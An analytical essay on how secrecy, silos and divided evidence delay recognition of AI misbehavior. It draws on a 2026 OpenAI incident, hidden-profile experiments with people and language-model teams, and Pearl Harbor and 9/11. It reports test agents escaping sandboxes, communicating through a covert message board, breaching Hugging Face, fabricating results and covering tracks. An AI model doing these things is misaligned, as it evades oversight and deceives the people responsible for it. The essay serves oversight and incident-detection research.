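# How secrecy and compartmentalization can delay recognition of early AI misbehavior

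## How a warning sign can be seen and still not be recognized

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) using an improvised message board that nobody had meant to exist. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, the leaders responding to a break-in on the service that hosted the board did not know the board existed. OpenAI described this gap in knowledge that August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. By then, agents under test had gone on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

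Organizations often hold a warning before they understand it. Inquiries into Pearl Harbor and September 11 made this pattern famous, and a common explanation is that different offices held different pieces of information and secrecy rules stopped them from comparing them. The same could happen with AI. Companies and governments test powerful systems privately, and early signs of dangerous behavior tend to appear in logs and internal messages before the public sees a product. The recognition delay is the time between when someone first observes a sign and when someone able to act understands it. At OpenAI it lasted about eight weeks, from late May to July 20, when staff connected their agents with the intrusion. Secrecy can lengthen this delay, but so can poor monitoring, bad judgment and disorganization. Requiring people to share more information fixes only the delays caused by not sharing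 it.

### What counts as misbehavior

AI misbehavior is conduct outside the limits that a system's developers or users have set, such as entering systems without authorization, deceiving people, tampering with tests, or evading oversight. It does not include ordinary wrong answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven behaviors, adding resistance to shutdown, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and gradual drift after release, among others. The institute borrowed its method from intelligence analysts, who distinguish an indicator (a kind of behavior that would signal trouble) from an indication (documented evidence that the behavior has occurred). The paper's scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and correction no longer works. Isolated incidents in real use are level 2, and several incidents with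 a consistent pattern across deployments are level 3. Telling these two levels apart requires reports from several deployments, so an engineer who sees only one cannot do it.

Such signs are no longer rare. A May 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The cases included escapes from test environments, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied METR with their most capable internal models and much unpublished information.

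The Decoder calls all 44 of these events incidents, but narrower terms make it easier to trace who knew what. An incident is an event in which an AI system acted outside its authorized limits and caused harm or unauthorized access. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. On May 8, 2026, for example, an agent in an OpenAI training run could not open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried and failed to get an internal server to access the internet for it. A near miss has no outside victim to report it, so any record of it has to come from whoever was watching the system.

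A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that springs from the same fault as a later serious one. By May 26 other agents had succeeded with the kind of attack that failed on May 8. In July agents again got out through the same service, this time on their way to Hugging Face, but they used a different software flaw. Whether the May event was a precursor depends on how an engineer defines the fault. It was not if the fault is the particular flaw, but it was if the fault is the design, which let supposedly isolated agents reach a server that could itself reach the internet. The definition matters in practice because OpenAI's repairs in early July blocked the paths it knew of, and agents were back on the internet within two days.

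### Rules and habits that keep information apart

When a government classifies information, such as the name of an undercover agent, it legally marks the information as secret, which limits who may see it and makes disclosure punishable. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, a US official may classify information only after determining that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

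Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance may see secret information only if their task requires it, so an analyst of Asian shipping, however senior, has no claim to a file on European arms sales. The official US definition, in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), leaves the decision to the person who already holds the information. According to a US government pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault, the holder must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need. This can make patterns harder to spot, because the holder has to judge relevance before the other person has seen the material, and a fragment that looks trivial to the holder may matter a great deal to someone with a different fragment.

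Compartmentalization divides information among groups so that none has all of it. AI companies do this without any government order. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was using "information tenting" in 2025. Employees could discuss the model later released as o1 only with colleagues who also had access to that project. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the restrictions also applied to senior staff, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

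Trade secrecy, legal privilege and non-disclosure agreements have a similar effect. A company can lose trade secret protection for commercially valuable information, such as a model's training recipe, if it doesn't take care to keep that information secret. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court, and it can extend to experts whom the lawyer hires. In the Hugging Face case, some outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI to assist its counsel. OpenAI published its main findings anyway, but a company with a similar arrangement might choose not to. People who sign a non-disclosure agreement promise not to reveal what they learn. Americans with access to classified information sign one called SF 312, and technology companies commonly ask employees and outside testers to sign similar agreements.

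Reporting can become siloed without any rule requiring it, when reports travel up separate lines and nobody compares them. The gap between OpenAI's team in May and its leaders in July looks like an example of this. The company wrote afterwards that agents' behavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. It responded with a common procedure for escalating reports of misaligned behavior.

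A silo and a secret can look alike because both leave someone uninformed. A manager can break a silo by copying one more person on an email, but someone who shares a classified file that way may be committing a crime.

### From event to action

Six steps have to happen before a warning does any good, and when there is a delay, it helps to identify which step failed. The recognition delay runs from the second step to the fifth.

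| Step | What it takes | How secrecy can break it | How it can fail without secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | An AI system misbehaves | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 2. Observation | A person or an automated monitor notices | Seldom | Nobody monitors that system |
| 3. Report | The observer tells someone else | A contract or clearance rule silences the observer | The observer thinks it trivial, or has no one to tell |
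| 4. Fusion | Someone sets the report beside others | Nobody may hold both reports | Reports go up separate lines out of habit |
| 5. Understanding | Someone able to act grasps what the reports mean | The right specialist has no access | People with all the facts misread them |
| 6. Action | Someone with authority stops the activity or fixes the fault | Seldom | The person in charge understands and carries on |

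Secrecy does most of its damage at the steps in the middle of the table. A contractor who sees a model falsify a test result may tell nobody outside the project because of a non-disclosure agreement, or may tell nobody at all because they overestimate what the agreement forbids. Fusion, which combines information from different sources, is even more vulnerable because it requires one person or office to have access to everything relevant, and compartments are designed to prevent that access.

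The loss of expertise is easier to overlook. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) reviewed the case against state secrecy and found that even perfectly virtuous secret-keepers may overlook important facts and amplify their existing biases, because the people who would have objected are excluded. A network engineer who finds an unexplained administrator account will look for an intruder, while a researcher who studies how models learn to cheat might ask which AI agent created it and why.

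Other failures could happen even in an organization with no secrets. One is a failure to observe. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. It estimates that its newer monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Another is misjudging a sign that has been observed. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and advised that the test could continue.

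Sometimes people receive a warning and set it aside. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about inadequate monitoring of models during testing. According to the Times, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The emails were about weak safeguards, not a particular act by a model. But if the account is right, they reached people with the authority to respond, so sharing them more widely would not have helped.

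A real case can involve more than one kind of failure. The people who responded on June 27 knew about the message board, but the leaders of the next response, eight days later, did not. Staff who judge a finding harmless have little reason to report it to senior staff, so an apparent failure to report may have begun as a misreading. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the wider implications of the board and the internet access "were not yet understood" in early July, which is consistent with either a failure to report or a misreading.

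Secrecy can be blamed for a delay only if someone had the missing information, a restriction kept it from someone else, and that other person would probably have understood it in time. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because early signs seem easy to interpret once the outcome is known. OpenAI says cautiously that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

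### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which people know are being kept from them, from deep secrets, which they don't suspect exist. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there. The discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she won't know to ask, however vigilant she is.

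Scheppele had private dealings in mind. Pozen adapted the idea to governments, where a secret usually has many keepers and many outsiders, and where some officials know things that others do not. He treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. In the deepest secrets, a small group of similarly placed officials conceals that the information exists, so outsiders cannot check or influence its use. In the shallowest, ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what.

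Who knows a secret can matter as much as how many people know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. If only intelligence officers know of the plan, it may go ahead unchallenged, but the outcome may change if a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose first duty is to enforce the law, also know. An AI company's security staff might likewise gain more from one colleague who studies model behavior than from ten more security engineers. Timing also matters, because outsiders can't influence a decision if they learn of it only after it has been made.

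How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it, a difficulty that Pozen admits he cannot fully resolve. In the Second World War, everyone expected the American government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. Similarly, the public knew in 2026 that AI companies ran hacking tests on their models, but not that the models being tested were leaving each other messages.

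Deep secrets make outside scrutiny harder. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that people who use the US Freedom of Information Act have difficulty requesting records they do not know exist. The Hugging Face affair involved both deep and shallow secrets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and asked about it. She got no answer, but the prompt is a shallow secret because she knew to ask about it. The message board was a much deeper secret until OpenAI described it at a security conference in August. One of the outside investigators who studied the agents' behavior recalls, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, starting work a week before that talk with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. If an investigator could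 be that wrong, members of the public had little chance of knowing what to ask.

Under Scheppele's definition, a secret requires someone to conceal it on purpose. OpenAI's account does not describe anyone hiding the board from the leaders of the July response, so by that definition it was not a secret from them. But the silo left them in the same position as classification would have, because they did not know there was anything to ask about.

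### Why organizations keep secrets

Most of this secrecy has respectable reasons behind it. Pozen sets out four arguments for secrecy in government. It keeps useful information, including the identity of intelligence sources, from adversaries. It lets officials speak frankly and change their minds. It protects the privacy of people in government files. Finally, a blanket rule of secrecy costs less to run than a decision about each document, which partly explains why organizations withhold more than they need to.

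AI companies have similar concerns. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI's tents and offline systems were partly meant to prevent such leaks and to stop rivals from copying its work. Unpatched flaws also call for discretion. On July 6 OpenAI privately told JFrog, the developer of the compromised software, about a vulnerability that its agents had found. Publishing the details before JFrog had a fix would have put other users of the software at risk. A harm that can follow from spreading true information is called an information hazard. Customers and bystanders also have reason to expect discretion. OpenAI's report calls one company "Organization 1", so Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, could report only that the agents had also used an account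 at an unnamed service.

The same reasons for secrecy can also serve as a pretext. Pozen relates critics' point that state secrecy lets officials pursue private or partisan gain and hide abuses. An outsider often cannot tell whether a secret protects a customer or the organization's reputation. Pozen concludes that there are many good arguments for keeping secrets but that they rarely justify deep ones, since an organization can usually admit that it is withholding something without revealing what. The outside inquiry at OpenAI did roughly this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also gave the dates they had examined, June 26 to July 13, so readers can see that the late May sighting fell outside that period.

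## Models and experiments on divided evidence

Researchers studied failures to combine evidence long before AI became a common concern. Historians and sociologists developed theories of these failures from past disasters. Engineers calculated how much worse decisions are when the evidence stays scattered, and psychologists observed small groups trying to put scattered evidence together.

### Three accounts of missed warnings

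In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is a sign that points to a particular danger, and noise is everything that arrives along with it, including signs that point to some other danger or to none. Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack of 1941, but that these were spread across different agencies, where some got lost in the noise and others were held up by slow bureaucracy or security rules. Her theory helps explain why signs that look clear in hindsight were hard to spot at the time among hundreds of other documents. It also suggests that sharing everything may not solve the problems secrecy creates, because a bigger pile of documents contains more noise.

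*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the decision of an analyst who has seen some signs of a coming attack and must either alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. The choice depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, how much each sign changes that estimate, whether the signs are independent, and how fast the crisis is moving. An analyst who can see only a few of the signs will tend to wait longer, even if their judgment is perfect.

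In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters, focusing more on the years before each one than on the final days. He found rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention from the real one, and complaints from outsiders that officials had brushed aside. He called the time when such troubles build up unnoticed the incubation period. It lasts until some event makes it impossible to keep believing that all is well.

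Unevenly held information helps prolong incubation. When several parties deal with the same problem using slightly different facts, each can form a reasonable but wrong picture of it. In one of Turner's cases, an express train hit a road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon, England. The railway knew how little warning its new barriers gave, and the haulage crew knew how slowly their load moved. If a network engineer looked for a human intruder when an AI agent was to blame, the supposed intruder would be a decoy in Turner's sense.

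The American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that an organization can hide a risk from itself without anyone meaning to. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets in cold weather. News coverage of the presidential commission's report focused on the idea that managers had broken safety rules. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said she had discovered that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

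Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015) argues that engineers and managers came to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years, which she called the normalization of deviance. Structural secrecy, her term for the way an organization's ordinary structure, such as its division of labor, keeps people from learning what others know, helped this continue. According to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, knowledge at NASA had dispersed into silos, and a tendency toward secrecy inside them made matters worse. Another summary, by Psych Safety, stresses that engineers did speak up, but the relevant information never came together in one place.

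Vaughan later used the argument against the common picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules whenever it pays. Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) points out that when a task is divided among many people, each person's contribution can be legitimate even though the combined result is a violation that some of them know nothing about. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits. If she is right, threatening to punish people who conceal risks will do little about risks that nobody is deliberately hiding.

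Structural secrecy explains the years of accepted damage before the Challenger disaster better than it explains the final night. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their managers heard this warning but overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

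All three theories work backward from disasters, which is a weakness because many organizations have silos, noisy files and comfortable beliefs but never suffer a catastrophe that leads to an inquiry. The case studies show how divided evidence can delay recognition, but not how often it does or by how much.

### Ten labs and one behavior

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how long the delay could be. Ten AI labs each see a certain behavior, such as an agent deleting its own logs, an average of 0.3 times a month. The cases occur randomly and independently, and an analyst needs three of them to suspect a pattern.

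If ten labs send their cases to the same analyst, and three arrive each month in total, the analyst receives the third after one month on average. If each lab keeps its own records, a typical lab waits 10 months for its third case. The first lab to reach three does so after about 3.2 months on average, but the other nine don't know unless that lab tells them.

Real records also contain harmless lookalikes, such as a log that an agent cleared because its task required it. If each lab records 0.1 of these a month and can't tell them from actual misbehavior, lookalikes alone would take 30 months on average to reach three in a single lab. In the pool they would take only three months, so a threshold of three would soon produce false alarms and has to be raised.

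The pool still has an advantage. Over three months, one lab expects 0.3 lookalikes. The standard deviation of a random count like this, which measures how much it varies by chance, is the square root of its average, or about 0.55 here. The real behavior adds 0.9 cases, which puts it about 1.6 standard deviations above the background. In the pool, the behavior adds nine cases to a background of three, whose standard deviation is about 1.7, so it is 5.2 standard deviations above the background. Pooling increases the signal tenfold but the random variation only by the square root of ten, so the ratio of signal to variation improves by a factor of about 3.2.

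Correlated errors reduce this gain. If the lookalike counts at any two labs have a correlation of ρ, pooling n labs improves the ratio of signal to background variation by √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)), which equals √n only when ρ is zero. With ten labs and a correlation of 0.1, the signal is 3.8 standard deviations above the background instead of 5.2. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.7 above. If the errors are perfectly correlated, ten labs do no better than one. The gain can never exceed 1/√ρ however many labs take part, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labs would do slightly worse than ten independent ones.

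AI labs could easily have correlated errors. They may buy the same monitoring software, run the same public tests or build on the same open model, and a bug in any of these would produce false signs of misbehavior at many labs at once. Two labs testing the same model might also each report the same case. A blind spot shared by every lab's monitor would do even more damage, because the labs would have no evidence of the behavior to pool.

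### Verdicts in place of data

In the example so far, the labs hand over every case. A lab with secrets to protect might prefer to send only a conclusion, such as "we have a problem" or "nothing to report". Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar choice. In *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) use the term decentralized detection for the problem in which local sensors process their observations before sending the results to a fusion center.

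*Decentralized Detection* (Tsitsiklis, 1993) set out the standard model. One of several hypotheses is true, for instance that a behavior is present or that it is absent. Each site sees some evidence and sends the center one message from a short list, perhaps only yes or no. The center combines the messages and decides which hypothesis to accept. A designer chooses the rules for the sites and the center together to make the final decision as reliable as possible.

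When there are two hypotheses and the sites' errors are independent, each site can do its part by comparing a likelihood ratio with a threshold and answering yes or no. The ratio is how many times more probable the site's evidence is if the behavior is present than if it is absent. If all the sites use the same rule and the center has no evidence of its own, the center only has to count the yeses and raise the alarm when there are enough of them.

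The ten labs can show what this costs. The table assumes independent errors, includes the lookalikes, and covers a period of three months.

| Arrangement | When the alarm goes off | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | It has three cases | 0.4% | 12% |
| Ten labs with separate records | Any one of them has three cases | 3.5% | 72% |
| Ten labs that each send a yes or no | At least six have seen any case at all | 2.4% | 85% |
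| Ten labs that send every case | The total reaches eight | 1.2% | 91% |

Labs that exchange yes-or-no messages do much better than isolated labs, but labs that share the cases themselves do better still, with fewer false alarms and fewer misses. This is because a lab that has seen four cases sends the same yes as a lab that has seen one.

A lab's report of even one case is useful to the center here, although one case is a poor reason for the lab itself to raise an alarm, since lookalikes alone produce at least one in 26% of three-month periods. If each lab instead reported only when it had the three cases it needs to convince itself, and the center raised an alarm at the first yes, the results would be those in the second row of the table. Waiting for two yeses would nearly eliminate false alarms but would catch the behavior only about a third of the time. Tsitsiklis makes the general point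 that the best messages for the center may be very poor local decisions. A regulator who asks companies whether they have found a serious problem could therefore learn less than one who asks whether they have seen anything of a certain kind, even if every company answers honestly.

The probability of a wrong decision also depends on the route that messages take. In a parallel arrangement, each site reports directly to the center, and the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of sites. In a chain, each site combines its own evidence with the message from the previous site and passes on a new message. A chain of two sites does at least as well as two sites reporting to a center that has no evidence of its own, but long chains usually do worse than parallel arrangements. If each message is a yes or no and there is a limit to how convincing any single observation can be, the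 probability of error never falls below some level above zero, however long the chain is. A report that passes through several layers of management, each of which reduces it to "fine" or "not fine", resembles such a chain.

Tsitsiklis's results depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet for a new kind of AI misbehavior. The designer has to know in advance how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, and nobody has those figures for a behavior that hasn't been described. The errors also have to be independent. Tsitsiklis notes that this assumption fails when the sites share a source of noise or are looking for an unknown signal, and without it the problem becomes intractable in general. For unfamiliar behavior, the theory probably understates how much information is lost by sending only verdicts, because a verdict records only the answer to a question someone thought to ask.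 If a lab keeps and shares its data, an analyst can later do a look-back review, searching old records for a newly described kind of event, but old yes-or-no verdicts are of little use for this.

### Groups that could have pooled their facts

The models so far assume that the center uses all the information it receives. People do this less reliably, and psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks to study how they fail. In these tasks, the members of a group together have enough facts to identify the best option, but each member's own facts make another option look better.

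In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students at Miami University in Ohio to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every student read all the points about every candidate. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student, so the group could reconstruct A's full record only by talking. The researchers warned everyone that other members of their group might have different information.

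Of the 18 groups in which everyone had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided. Discussion tended to reinforce the students' first impressions. In the groups whose materials tilted every member toward B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The researchers had expected groups that started out split between B and C to look more closely and discover A's merits, but these groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A with divided facts included at least two students who had favored A from the start.

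Stasser and Titus give two explanations for the result. First, a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Second, people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. In memory tests, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion than before, even though most had read those points at the outset. They did not remember noticeably more of the facts against the winner, which would have been new to many of them.

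*Twenty-five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) confirmed the pattern across 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned much more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or through computers.

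In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

In a detective task that Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale report in *Group composition and decision making*, groups that included people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers when each member had unique clues. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. The researchers think this happened because strangers combined their individual judgments, while acquaintances pooled their information.

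### Teams of language models

AI companies now use language models to help sort through logs and incident reports, and a team of models could in principle pool scattered information, which people do badly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose a place to go in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a bad choice. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does so alone. Two more private facts rule out the tunnel to East Town in the same way, leaving North Hill as the right answer.

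Across 15 models from four companies, teams with the facts divided among their members reached the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best performer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% as a team, 31 points below its score with full information. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in teams. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussing divided facts and 60.4% of the time with all the facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, respectively, on the same tasks.

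Further tests showed that the agents' difficulty was in sharing information. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent to summarize the discussion raised accuracy only to 24.1%, since a summary can't include what nobody has said. On the three tasks that people had attempted, telling the agents to be cooperative made little difference, and telling them to be combative kept teams from reaching a majority. Telling them to share all their information brought accuracy only to 46.7%. Agents in weak teams often agreed with the first plausible proposal, while those in the strongest teams remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

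Larger teams tended to do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven. However, most team sizes had only a handful of tasks, and teams of six did better than teams of five. A single dissenting agent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on a small set of tasks but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%, so appointing a devil's advocate does not reliably help.

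These figures probably exaggerate the problem for two reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents mostly failed with partial information and succeeded with all of it. The models tested are also older than those in wide use by late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control what agents communicate, still treats the problem as unsolved. It describes existing methods for organizing teams of models as partial solutions, some of which work well when the agents already share most of the information.

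### How far the experiments reach

Students in these experiments were free to share everything they remembered. The results show that groups can fail to combine their information even when nothing prevents it, so lifting a restriction does not guarantee that people will use the information it hid. The experiments do not test secrecy or measure how much a restriction adds to the failure.

The failure rates in hidden-profile experiments do not carry over to institutions, because the researchers built the tasks to mislead. Stasser and Titus also describe ways of dividing facts in which each member's incomplete share still favors the best option, so the group can do well without pooling anything. Nobody knows how often the evidence in a real investigation is arranged as unhelpfully as in a hidden profile. The experimenters also decided in advance which answer was best, while people investigating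 an odd log entry may not know what the options are.

Student groups have some disadvantages compared with institutions, and some advantages. Stasser and Titus's students took part for course credit, met for one session, and had to rely on memory because they handed back their reading before the discussion. An incident team has files, weeks to work, and colleagues whose specialties it knows. But an institution also has far more material to sift, and its members work in different buildings or companies, often under rules about whom they may talk to, whereas the students knew who else had information and could ask them.

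The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that groups decide better when unshared facts come out, since it appears in studies of both people and models. HiddenBench suggests that a modest routine can bring those facts out. In one trial, each agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the team voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80%, although the agents were not told to reveal everything. This may not mean that partial disclosure is enough for an organization with secrets to keep, because the agents had very few private facts. In the emergency task each had exactly one, so an agent that shared "one or two facts" could have revealed all its private information.

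## Surprise attacks: what was known, and who was not told

Unlike the students in hidden-profile experiments, officials who hold evidence of a coming attack may be under orders not to discuss it, or may not know whom to ask. After an attack, official inquiries usually reconstruct who knew what and when, which helps show whether secrecy caused a missed warning or the people who had the evidence misread it.

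### Pearl Harbor

By 1941 American codebreakers could read the messages Tokyo sent to its embassies and consulates. The Army and Navy called this material MAGIC and gave it to very few people, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had found out. A joint committee of Congress investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor and published its report in July 1946. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of that report by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, names some of those who were not given MAGIC. The FBI was responsible for catching spies, but never learned that in February 1941 Tokyo had sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the espionage information it wanted. A general who ran a branch of Army intelligence had no permission to read MAGIC, although one of his subordinates delivered it to other people. The committee concluded that officials had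 come to value keeping the codebreaking secret more than the information it produced.

One of the messages that never reached Hawaii was about Pearl Harbor itself. On September 24, Toyoda (1941), Japan's foreign minister, asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbor into five areas, report which warships were in each and, if possible, note when two or more were alongside the same wharf. The US Army translated the request on October 9, 59 days before the attack. Another request, for reports on the ships at least twice a week, was translated on December 3. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* lists decoded messages that Washington did not send to Admiral Husband Kimmel, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, although it used them in writing some of its dispatches to him.

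Secrecy was only part of the reason the commanders in Hawaii were not told. The Army did not trust its own codes enough to send MAGIC to Hawaii, and its intelligence chief believed the Navy would pass on anything important. Two senior admirals in Washington thought Kimmel was already receiving MAGIC, and in more than six months neither of them checked. No high-ranking officer in Washington saw much significance in the request for ship positions. Kimmel's staff might have, since the ships were theirs. The committee thought the commanders in Hawaii should have had the request, although it did not regard the request as proof of a plan to bomb the harbor.

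Washington sent warnings. On November 27 the Navy told Kimmel to treat its dispatch as "a war warning". It expected landings in Southeast Asia or the Philippines. The Army told Lieutenant General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, that Japan might take hostile action at any moment, and instructed him to confine the news to "minimum essential officers". *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces both texts. The committee thought Short had read the Army's instruction too narrowly and left out officers who needed the warning. Kimmel failed to make sure that the admiral in charge of the Navy's patrol planes knew of the warning, and another admiral took a task force to sea without hearing of any warning.

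Other information did not pass between the Army and Navy headquarters, though they were on the same island. Kimmel learned on December 2 that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, and from December 3 that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. He did not tell Short about either. Kimmel later said he had not thought the destruction of the codes vitally important, but Short said that no other information would have affected him more. Short may have heard about it from one of his own intelligence officers, but the evidence is disputed. In *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, a review for the Pentagon, Dorn (1995) found that the two men got on well but felt it improper to ask about each other's professional affairs. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army had put its radar,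 guns and fighters on alert. Even after the attack, when there was no longer a secret to protect, it took two days for Kimmel to learn that Army radar had tracked the Japanese planes back to the north.

The inquiries were cautious about whether more sharing would have changed the outcome. The joint committee pointed out that the two commanders already had considerable evidence between them, including the missing carriers and, on the morning of December 7, a submarine near the harbor and a radar contact more than 130 miles out. On the evening of December 6, an officer brought Short the transcript of a suspicious telephone call to Japan about planes, searchlights and ships, but Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was "too intelligence conscious". In a review reprinted in the U.S. Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*, the Navy's senior lawyer agreed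 that any causal link between Washington's silence toward Kimmel and the damage was "entirely speculative".

Dorn thought the commanders might have acted differently with more intelligence and clearer guidance. In his view, better choices might not have stopped the attack but could have reduced the losses. The Army's anti-aircraft batteries did not get into action during the first wave, and only four of its fighters took off. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, and the restrictions plausibly account for some unknown share of those deaths.

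The committee also thought officials could have avoided much of the conflict between secrecy and warning by paraphrasing the messages to hide the source of the information, then sending commanders the paraphrase with Washington's best estimate of what it meant.

### September 11

The barriers to sharing information before September 11, 2001, were more numerous and harder to trace to a single decision. The best known was "the wall", the rules and habits that kept FBI intelligence agents apart from criminal investigators and prosecutors. Intelligence agents could get court permission for wiretaps on grounds that would not have been enough in a criminal case, and the wall was meant to stop prosecutors from using those wiretaps to get around the stricter criminal standard. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the poor sharing of threat information in the summer of 2001 on 1995 Justice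 Department memos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff of the official inquiry called this an oversimplification in a study. FBI officials had applied the rules much more strictly than the memos required.

The table sets out the leads that later attracted the most attention.

| Lead | Who knew, and when | What stopped it | Would sharing have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, two future hijackers | The CIA knew in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | Nobody put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then thought the wall barred criminal investigators from the search | Quite possibly. Both men used their real names in the United States |
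| The Phoenix memo | On July 10, 2001, an FBI agent in Arizona suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools | Managers at headquarters did not see it before the attacks, although no secrecy rule kept it from them | Probably not by itself, because the agent did not know of the plot |
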